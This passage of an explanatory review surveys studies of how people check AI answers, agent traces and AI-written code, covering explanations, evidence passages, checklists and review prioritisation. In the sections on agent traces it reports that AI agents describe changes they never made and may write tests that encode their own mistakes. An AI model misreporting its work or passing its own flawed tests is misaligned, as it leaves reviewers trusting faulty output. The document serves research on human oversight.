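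Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are right far more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would still raise accuracy on realistic data. At the rates in the table, highlights raise accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, accuracy would be 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. But accepting every answer without checking it would be 90% accurate, so the gain is little evidence that highlights help people find errors.

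The same model wrote the answer and chose the highlights, so a wrong answer came with coloured links to real facts in the question. People may have taken these links as proof that the model had used the facts properly. Highlighting a sentence that conflicts with the answer could have a different effect. In the earlier experiment by Krishna and colleagues, highlighting sentences in the source did not change people's accuracy, so highlights aren't always harmful.

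### Explanations and over-reliance

An early comparison of explanations with passages also found that people were willing to accept wrong AI output. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia facts and tried to make them misleading. Participants saw each claim either alone or with one of four aids: ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation, explanations for and against the claim, or the paragraphs and an explanation together.

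Overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. The explanation looks like the better tool overall, but not when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was for 78% of the claims.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
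|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, participants did worse with its explanation than with no help. Many wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation. Those who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so by noticing that it contradicted itself.

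Giving people the paragraphs as well as ChatGPT's explanation did not clearly fix this. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone, and still got only 43% right where ChatGPT was wrong. These numbers are uncertain because each condition had only 16 people, who each saw about four or five wrong explanations. The paragraphs were also a weak alternative because participants skimmed them. Ten paragraphs of 188 words each come to 1,880 words, which participants got through at about 740 words a minute.

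In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) replicated the main finding with 308 people and a newer set of answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or whose explanations contained inconsistencies.

But explanations don't always have this effect. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. People used 36% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39% with an explanation defending the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. None of these differences was significant, and d′ calculated from the published rates is about 1.0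 in all three groups.

Participants were less likely to open all the evidence when they had either kind of explanation (55% and 57%) than when they had none (83%), but they did about as well. However, with roughly 280 wrong verdicts per group, the study could have missed a real increase of several percentage points in over-reliance.

Warren and colleagues may have found so little harm because the evidence was easy to access. They cite an earlier study in which people followed links to outside sources for only 22% to 28% of answers, whereas nearly everyone in their own experiment opened some of the evidence. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants with explanations had nothing to open. The wording could matter too, since "do more research" is easier to say about a plausible verdict than "incorrect".

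The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a test of logical reasoning, where they helped participants use correct AI answers and avoid wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes this test, with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission exam. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of the correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw the AI's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

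An LSAT question contains everything a person needs to check the AI's reasoning. But when an AI explains what a pipe study reports, the engineer has to go back to the study to find any misreport. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

### Arguments for and against

One way to keep a one-sided explanation from misleading people is to also show the case against the answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right. People did no better with the arguments for and against than with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

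A model can write a convincing case for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and gave the correct rank, fifth, when arguing against it. A participant who didn't know baseball had no way to choose between the two arguments. In about a quarter of cases, participants decided because ChatGPT had failed to argue the side it was given, so both arguments supported the same answer. Newer models are probably better at arguing either side, and reviewers would then lose this clue.

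Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea on exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of their participants. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four correct and four wrong answers.

| Shown with the problem and answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (derived) |
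|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Explanation for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning had the same accuracy (60.4%) as people who saw the two-sided explanation, and a d′ at least as high. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation differed mainly in the criterion, which measures how readily people accept an answer. People who saw it were about as ready to reject an answer as people who saw no explanation, while the full reasoning or an explanation in favour of the answer made people more accepting. Each group judged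 only about 100 wrong answers, so even the drop from 54% to 47% could be chance.

All the d′ values are low because participants could not solve the problems or look anything up. Two good arguments can make a reviewer more cautious, but she still needs a way to tell which one is correct.

### Selecting evidence or recommending a verdict

When software finds passages for a reviewer, she still has to decide what they show. When it gives her an explanation that defends the answer, it has already made that decision, and she only has to agree. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, in which people often did better when a machine gathered information for them but became less able to notice and recover from errors when it made the decisions. People who no longer work through the information stop paying attention to it and know less about the situation when something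 goes wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this distinction at Google DeepMind with a single fact-checking tool. The tool splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects short quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. Different groups of online workers saw different parts of its output, all based on the same search. The workers judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and could also search the web themselves.

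The main results cover 280 sentences on which the tool had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than those without help. No other version of the output led to a significant improvement.

The quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the tool's verdict would have been right. Where its verdict would have been wrong, accuracy was 64% with quotations and 62% without, so they did no detectable harm. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the tool was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where the tool was wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

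Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which workers saw one full output with the case that the sentence was accurate and another with the case that it was inaccurate. Workers did about as well as they did with no help, whether the tool was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored both sides.

Quotations still help when the verdict is wrong, perhaps because a tool can find the right page and misread it. If the department's software found the paragraph about partial pipe replacement but labeled the 40% claim correct, the engineer could still notice the problem by reading the paragraph. She might not read that far if the verdict appeared above it.

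These results come from people without much experience, and experience affects how much the tool helps. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. On the sentences where the tool was unsure, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers significantly less accurate than they were without help (p = 0.004).

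That round is the closest thing here to a test with professionals. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to be less inclined to accept AI explanations, because they care about the result and know how their sources are laid out. The practised workers give some reason to doubt this, because although they were better at the task, a wrong verdict could still lead them into mistakes they would have avoided alone.

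The AI's verdict can also be shown after the reader has reached her own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing the advice. The engineer could read the passages, enter her verdict and then see the AI's. She would spend extra time only on the claims where she and the AI disagreed, although she would still miss any error they had both accepted.

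### Better checking or quicker acceptance?

People with passages accepted answers less often than people with the full article, and they flagged at least as many of the wrong ones, so the shorter evidence did not mainly make them accept answers faster. Summaries made no detectable difference to what people flagged. Highlights made students accept more wrong answers, even though they didn't shorten the text. Acceptance therefore seems to depend less on how much people read than on whether the display presents an argument for the answer.

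There is less support for the stronger claim that short evidence makes people better at finding errors. Irons and colleagues found that d′ was about the same with passages as with the full article. People given passages detected more errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. Jain and colleagues found that quotations chosen by the Google DeepMind tool improved accuracy, but they compared the quotations with unaided web searching, not with a full source already on the screen, so the benefit may have come from finding the right page.

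The planted errors may also have made passages look better than they are. A study in Alberta appears nowhere in an article about Scotland, so a reviewer who finds no support for it in three paragraphs can correctly reject it. But the 40% claim only leaves out a condition, and the top-ranked passage seems to confirm it.

That passage could affect the engineer much like the highlights in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, because it shows her that the AI took the figure from a real study. She may then accept the claim quickly and feel that she has checked it. None of these experiments compared how often people catch this kind of error with passages and with the full source, which is the comparison that would matter most to her.

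## Reviewing what AI agents did

In the experiments so far, people compared a finished answer with a text. If an AI agent produced the lead pipe report, the engineer also has a trace, a record of the steps the agent took. It might show that the agent ran 15 searches, opened 22 web pages, downloaded a spreadsheet of water tests, deleted some rows and calculated the 40% drop.

A trace is harder to divide than a report. At 30 seconds per verdict, judging 60 steps separately would take the engineer half an hour, not counting reading time. The steps also depend on each other. Suppose the agent deleted the rows for every house where the crew had replaced only part of the pipe, because those rows had a blank column. The calculation it ran 30 steps later is correct for the remaining rows, so a reviewer who sees only that step has no reason to object.

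The agent's error may also be an omission, such as not opening the study on partial replacement. All 60 steps it took can then be fine, just as all 40 claims in a misleading report can be true.

### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Magentic-UI's standard trace lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

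In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

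The other set tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the trace showed that three items had been added and the participant believed it, but the browser's shopping cart contained only two.

These failure rates measure the combined performance of the agent and its user, not how often users detected errors. A weak agent on a hard task would produce many wrong answers even with a good reviewer. The study also had no second display for comparison.

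For the second study, the researchers condensed finished traces by hand in three ways: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a short written answer with citations that opened the relevant screenshots, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, and the checklist showed whether the agent had met it. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests. Participants could still open the full trace.

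| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

The checklist had the highest accuracy on both kinds of output, so people using it did not simply reject more. But each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Even without that problem, a difference of six errors out of 23 could be due to chance.

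The checklist was also the slowest design. Compared with the citations, people with the checklist caught 1.25 times as large a share of the errors but took 1.35 times as long. By the break-even rule, a reviewer with an endless queue would find slightly more errors per hour with the citations. The checklist does beat the flowchart on this measure, with ratios of 1.67 and 1.34. (The times include thinking aloud, so they would be shorter in ordinary work.)

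People often accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach made sense to them. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart makes this more likely, since it shows a sensible plan but not how well the agent carried it out. Explanations caused similar over-reliance in some of the earlier experiments. But people also struggled when they couldn't follow the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

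### A faster interface with the same number of errors found

The third study tested an interface that combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't determine whether it had, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the outputs were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

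| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on errors that people found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy on all outputs | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence on errors that people missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that results in seconds and results on a seven-point scale become comparable. For two separate sets of measurements, the formula is

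g = (difference between the averages / standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4 × (n − 2) − 1))

Here n is the total number of measurements. The second bracket shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. Participants found 13 errors with each interface, so n is 26. They were 41.2 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation of the times was about 61.7 seconds. That gives −0.67 × 0.97, or −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

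With only 12 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the result gives almost no evidence about whether the interface helped or hurt accuracy. An experiment with two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true g of 0.18.

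Based on the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published, participants found 13 of the 24 errors (54%) with the standard trace and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy improved only because participants wrongly rejected two correct outputs with the standard trace and none with the new interface.

The confidence result is more worrying, although it comes from only 11 missed errors per interface and its interval barely excludes zero. With the standard trace, people's confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so a manager could have used low ratings to choose answers for a second look. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so the ratings no longer helped distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

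The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Reviewers who used the checklist were therefore often checking the agent's assessment of its own work. Many participants avoided this by doing the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. They said they wouldn't do this for everyday tasks.

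The checklist gave participants only some help in spotting what the agent hadn't done. An assumption can hint that there was a path the agent didn't take, and a yellow question mark can hint that it looked for something and couldn't find it. But every participant felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

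### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Programmers have an advantage over people who check an agent's web research, because they can run the agent's code and see what happens. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers use this advantage by having 36 people each complete six short programming tasks while supervising a coding agent that wrote the code.

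In every task, the code had to pass automatic checks before a participant could hand it over. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a fault that made it fail the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They usually did try to check the code, as this breakdown shows.

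| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In 23 tasks, the additional checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases.

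One of the tasks was to add up a member's charges at a gym, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored cancelled charges, but it also ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could run the supplied example or test a cancelled charge and still get the right total. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero but the code returns $50.

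### Small evidence and diagnostic evidence

The refund test is diagnostic, which means that its result depends on whether the code is right or wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds of an error after the check = odds before × (chance of this result if there is an error / chance of this result if there is none)

Suppose one in ten pieces of code has the refund defect, so the odds of the defect are 1 to 9. The supplied example gives the right total with or without the defect, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many times the participant runs it. In the refund test, correct code returns zero and code with the defect never does. A result of zero therefore rules out this defect, and a result of $50 proves that the code is wrong.

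Both tests take only a moment to read, so their size doesn't explain the result. Another silent defect was even smaller, a single wrong character in code that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. The error made the code also merge classes that followed each other without a break. Only one of 12 participants fixed it, although they spent an average of almost nine minutes on the task. To expose the defect, they needed a test with two classes in the same room, one ending at 10:00 and the other starting at 10:00.

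The same distinction applies to the passages beside the engineer's claims. The top-ranked passage, on whole-pipe replacement, would be in the study whether or not partial replacement worked, so she can't use it to check whether the claim is too broad. Both it and the sentence about partial replacement are short and about the claim, but only that sentence is diagnostic for this error. Task-matched evidence therefore helps catch a particular error only if the match takes account of how the claim could be wrong.

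In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence, but only two of the other 36. Some of that difference must come from skill, because a good programmer is more likely to think of the right test and to understand the result. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The researchers didn't give anyone a diagnostic test, so we don't know how much weaker programmers would gain from one. They would probably still miss some defects, because in five of the 35 cases the participant had the revealing evidence and didn't see what it meant.

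After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before (92% and 91% of tasks) but recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Practice may explain the improvement, or participants may have become more suspicious. One participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results. The study does not report how often participants rejected correct code, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

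Participants' suspicion after a visible failure didn't seem to last long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This result is tentative because only six people were in the second situation.

### Does a smaller code change get a better review?

Software teams usually review code as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to the shared code. A pull request is an output unit whose size its author can choose, and the usual advice is to keep it small. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which reviewers were less able to detect defects in large changes.

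AI seems to make code changes larger and human review less thorough. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. After that request, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest. Over the study, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers surveyed and interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI-written code led them to review less deeply or to look only at high-level concerns.

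The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same, as did the measure of follow-up fixes. If reviewers were missing many more defects, the company should have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the measures miss many defects. AI-written changes also differed from the others in more than size, so the comparison doesn't establish causation. The study did not count how many defects reviewers found in changes of different sizes.

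*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the largest recent study of pull request size, covers code in general and analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any review comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would cut the odds by about 60%. This fits the idea that reviewers spread their attention more thinly over larger changes.

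Hidden bugs were more common in very small and very large pull requests than in mid-sized ones. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, the bug rate was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes may lack the context a reviewer needs, but small changes could also be repairs to troublesome code that soon needs another repair. The measure is also loose, because it relied on words such as "fix" and "fail" in the programmers' notes and counted 57% of all files as buggy. Size and bugs were only weakly associated, and the study did not assign sizes at random.

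Size may also affect whether reviewers accept a change. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AI agents' security-related pull requests touched 30 files on average, compared with 15 for their other pull requests, and reviewers merged them less often. Size accounted for most of that gap. Reviewers may have found more problems in the larger changes, or they may have been less willing to approve changes they couldn't finish reviewing. Merge rates can't distinguish a shift in sensitivity from a shift in the response criterion.

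Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer at the company flagged an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those of under 50 lines. That is at least 10 issues per 1,000 lines in the small changes, compared with at most 7.5 in the large ones. The reviewer may have missed more in the large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code. These figures cover only what an AI system flagged and don't measure what people catch.

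A small change can still be hard to review. In one of Anthropic's cases, an engineer changed a single line in a live service, the sort of change that normally gets a quick approval. It would have broken the service's login system, but the evidence for that lay in how the rest of the service worked. The automated reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

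Causal evidence has to come from older experiments on code written by people. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 programmers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game. The changes served two unrelated purposes and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received all the changes in one pull request, and the other half received the same changes split into two, one for each purpose.

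| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 s | 802 s | 0.66 |

In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, splitting the change did not help people find more defects or finish significantly sooner. It did reduce false alarms, perhaps because people no longer confused the change's two purposes. But there were only seven false alarms, and one researcher decided which comments were false alarms rather than useful suggestions, so a few different decisions could have erased the result. The experiment is also weak evidence about AI-written changes of 1,000 lines, because even the undivided version was short.

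Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that a defect's position within a code change can affect whether reviewers find it. They asked 106 developers to review five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the group. One defect was a condition that left out customers at membership level 2. The odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last file than in the first. For example, if half of reviewers found it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing command.

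Because Fregnan and colleagues assigned the order at random, the effect on the first defect is causal. It suggests that reviewers run out of attention before the end of a change, which would be a reason to make changes smaller. But the study didn't vary the size, and a reviewer who gets five small changes in a row may be just as tired by the fifth. None of these studies randomly varied the size of AI-written changes and counted the defects that people missed, so the usual advice to keep changes small is still mostly untested for AI-written code.

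### Questions a trace can answer

A reviewer who wants to know more about a change can ask its author. When the author is an agent, some of the answers are in the trace, but the trace may be too long to read. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose extracting the parts that answer reviewers' questions. They took seven questions from older research on code review, added four that matter more for AI-written code, and worked out what a trace records about each. The table gives a selection.

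| What the reviewer wants to know | What the trace records | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and instructions produced this? | All of it | – |
| Does it work? | Which checks the agent ran after its last edit, and their results | Whether those checks could reveal a defect |
| Was the change needed? | Whether the agent saw a failure before it edited anything | Whether the change is worth having |
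| Would another solution be better? | Edits that the agent tried and abandoned | Solutions it never tried |
| What else could this break? | Whether the agent searched for code that uses the part it changed, and which results it opened | Effects it never looked for |
| Does the description match the work? | Actions to compare with the agent's claims | Claims that match no recorded action |
| Who has the expertise to judge this? | Nothing | All of it |

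Only the question of where the change came from has a direct answer in the trace. For most of the other questions, the trace contains signals that a person has to interpret.

Estes and colleagues want every extracted item to point to the step it came from, and they want the agent's claims kept separate from what its tools returned. For example, "All tests pass" in the agent's final message is a claim, for which the evidence would be the recorded output of the test run. This matters because agents do describe work they haven't done. The paper cites an analysis of 23,247 AI-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a described change that wasn't in the code.

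They also want the reviewer to see who wrote each test. Passing tests don't guarantee that code is correct, though some developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated them as if they did. If an agent misreads the task and writes code that ignores refunds, it may also write a test that expects refunds to be ignored, and that test will pass. A test from the project's own suite won't be based on the same mistake, though it may not cover refunds at all. The reviewer should also know whether the agent changed a test between a failing run and a passing one.

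Nobody has yet tested whether these extracts help reviewers. Estes and colleagues plan an experiment in which people see the code changes alone, with the raw trace, or with the extract. They will mainly measure how often people approve incorrect changes. Some evidence suggests that the full trace won't be the best option. The paper cites work on AI reviewers in which the full trace did not give the best balance between catching incorrect changes and rejecting correct ones.

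An extract could also show some of what an agent didn't do. If the study of partial pipe replacement came up in the agent's search results but the agent never opened it, the trace contains both facts, and software could show them to the engineer in one line. That would lead her to the diagnostic evidence. But if the agent never searched for partial replacement, the trace has nothing to extract, and she would have to think of the question herself.

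## Choosing what to check first, and when to stop

When evidence is split into small units, a reviewer has more decisions to make and may not have time for all of them. Suppose the water department now orders 25 AI reports a month, each with 40 claims, and 100 of these 1,000 claims are wrong. At 1.75 minutes per claim, the engineer would need about 29 hours to check them all with passages. If she has 15 hours, she can check about 500, so she has to decide which ones to check and how far to trust the rest.

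Lawyers and medical researchers have a similar problem with documents. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find nearly every relevant email in a large archive. In a systematic review, researchers try to collect all the studies on a medical question, which can mean screening thousands of search results. Both groups use software that puts the most promising documents first.

### Continuous active learning

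The system in Zhang's one-hour experiment used continuous active learning. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that needs only a topic description or one relevant document to start:

1. The software takes the relevant document, or makes one up from the topic description, as its first example.
2. It adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, which most of them will be.
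3. It trains a classifier, a program that learns which words set the relevant examples apart, and then drops the random documents.
4. The classifier scores every document that nobody has judged, and the reviewer gets the one with the highest score.
5. She marks it relevant or not relevant, and the software adds her judgement to its examples.
6. The software returns to step 2, retrains and reranks everything that is left.

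Each batch is a tenth larger than the last, rounded up to a whole document. The reviewer therefore judges one document, then two, then three, and reaches a batch of 11 after 55 judgements. This way the software retrains most often at the start, when it has few examples to learn from.

The method can save a lot of reading, but it saves less when many of the documents are relevant. Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman used his judgements to simulate continuous active learning, with a second opinion wherever he and the software disagreed. One task was to find emails about a shooting at Virginia Tech that the state had to preserve for legal reasons. The simulated process found 96% of them with 40,522 judgements,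 while Christman had found 97% by reading everything. Picking out the emails that counted as archival records took 332,410 judgements out of a possible 381,819, because more than a quarter of the emails were records and the reviewer has to see each one.

### When the target is errors

Continuous active learning works because relevant documents resemble each other, but wrong claims often have little in common. If the engineer finds a claim with the wrong year, that does little to help the software find one that leaves out a condition. The ranking therefore has to be based mostly on something else, such as suspicion scores from an AI checker that compares each claim with its source.

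Suspicion isn't the only thing that matters. The value of checking a claim, per minute of the engineer's time, is roughly

p × d × h / t

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that she would notice, h is the harm if the error got through, and t is the time the check takes. Even if the department's founding date is twice as likely to be wrong as the 40% figure, she should check the 40% figure first, because an error there could lead the council to waste a great deal of money.

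Some people already decide what to verify based on the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Of those who had come across made-up content, 58% said they recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the answer. That is a bad way to choose what to check, since the most damaging errors may be in well-written answers. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

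An AI checker has a different weakness: it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. Suppose the checker puts 80 of the 100 wrong claims among its 200 most suspicious, but misreads the sources for the other 20 just as the first model did and rates those claims as fine. The engineer checks the top 200 and finds that two in five are wrong. Only one in 40 of the remaining claims is wrong, so she seems to have nearly finished, but a fifth of the errors are left and the ranking can't help her find them.

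Some evidence suggests where to start reading an agent's trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, or around step 11 of a 60-step trace. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A reviewer could therefore start with the early decisions and then look for later results that contradict them. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and every run in the sample had failed, so the study doesn't show how to choose which runs to open.

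### How much review a ranking saves

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different AI agents need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a confidence cutoff go to a person, and the rest go through unchecked. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

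R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts that go through unchecked, a is the share of those that are right, and h is now the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the 95% lower bound on R was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

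Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The best of the 16 agents reached only 71%, so stated confidence is a weak way to rank what needs checking.

The review figures assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Chatrath and colleagues chose this value for h, and no clinician reviewed the cases. GPT-5.4's cutoff would still qualify if reviewers got at least 80.5% right, and Sonnet 5's if they got at least 67.7% right. Comparisons at a single target are also rough, because some agents use only a few confidence values, which limits where the cutoff can be set. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same unaided accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence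 signal, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. This was because its nearest usable cutoff made it far more reliable than the target required.

### When to stop

People are bad at judging when they have found nearly everything. In an experiment by Blair and Maron, which Cormack and Grossman describe, lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had only about 20%.

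One common rule is based on how quickly the reviewer is finding relevant documents. A plot of relevant documents found against documents read climbs steeply and then flattens, and the reviewer stops some way past the bend, or "knee". A simpler rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant documents in a row. Neither rule is safe with an AI checker that shares the first model's mistakes, because the engineer in the example above would see a long run of correct claims.

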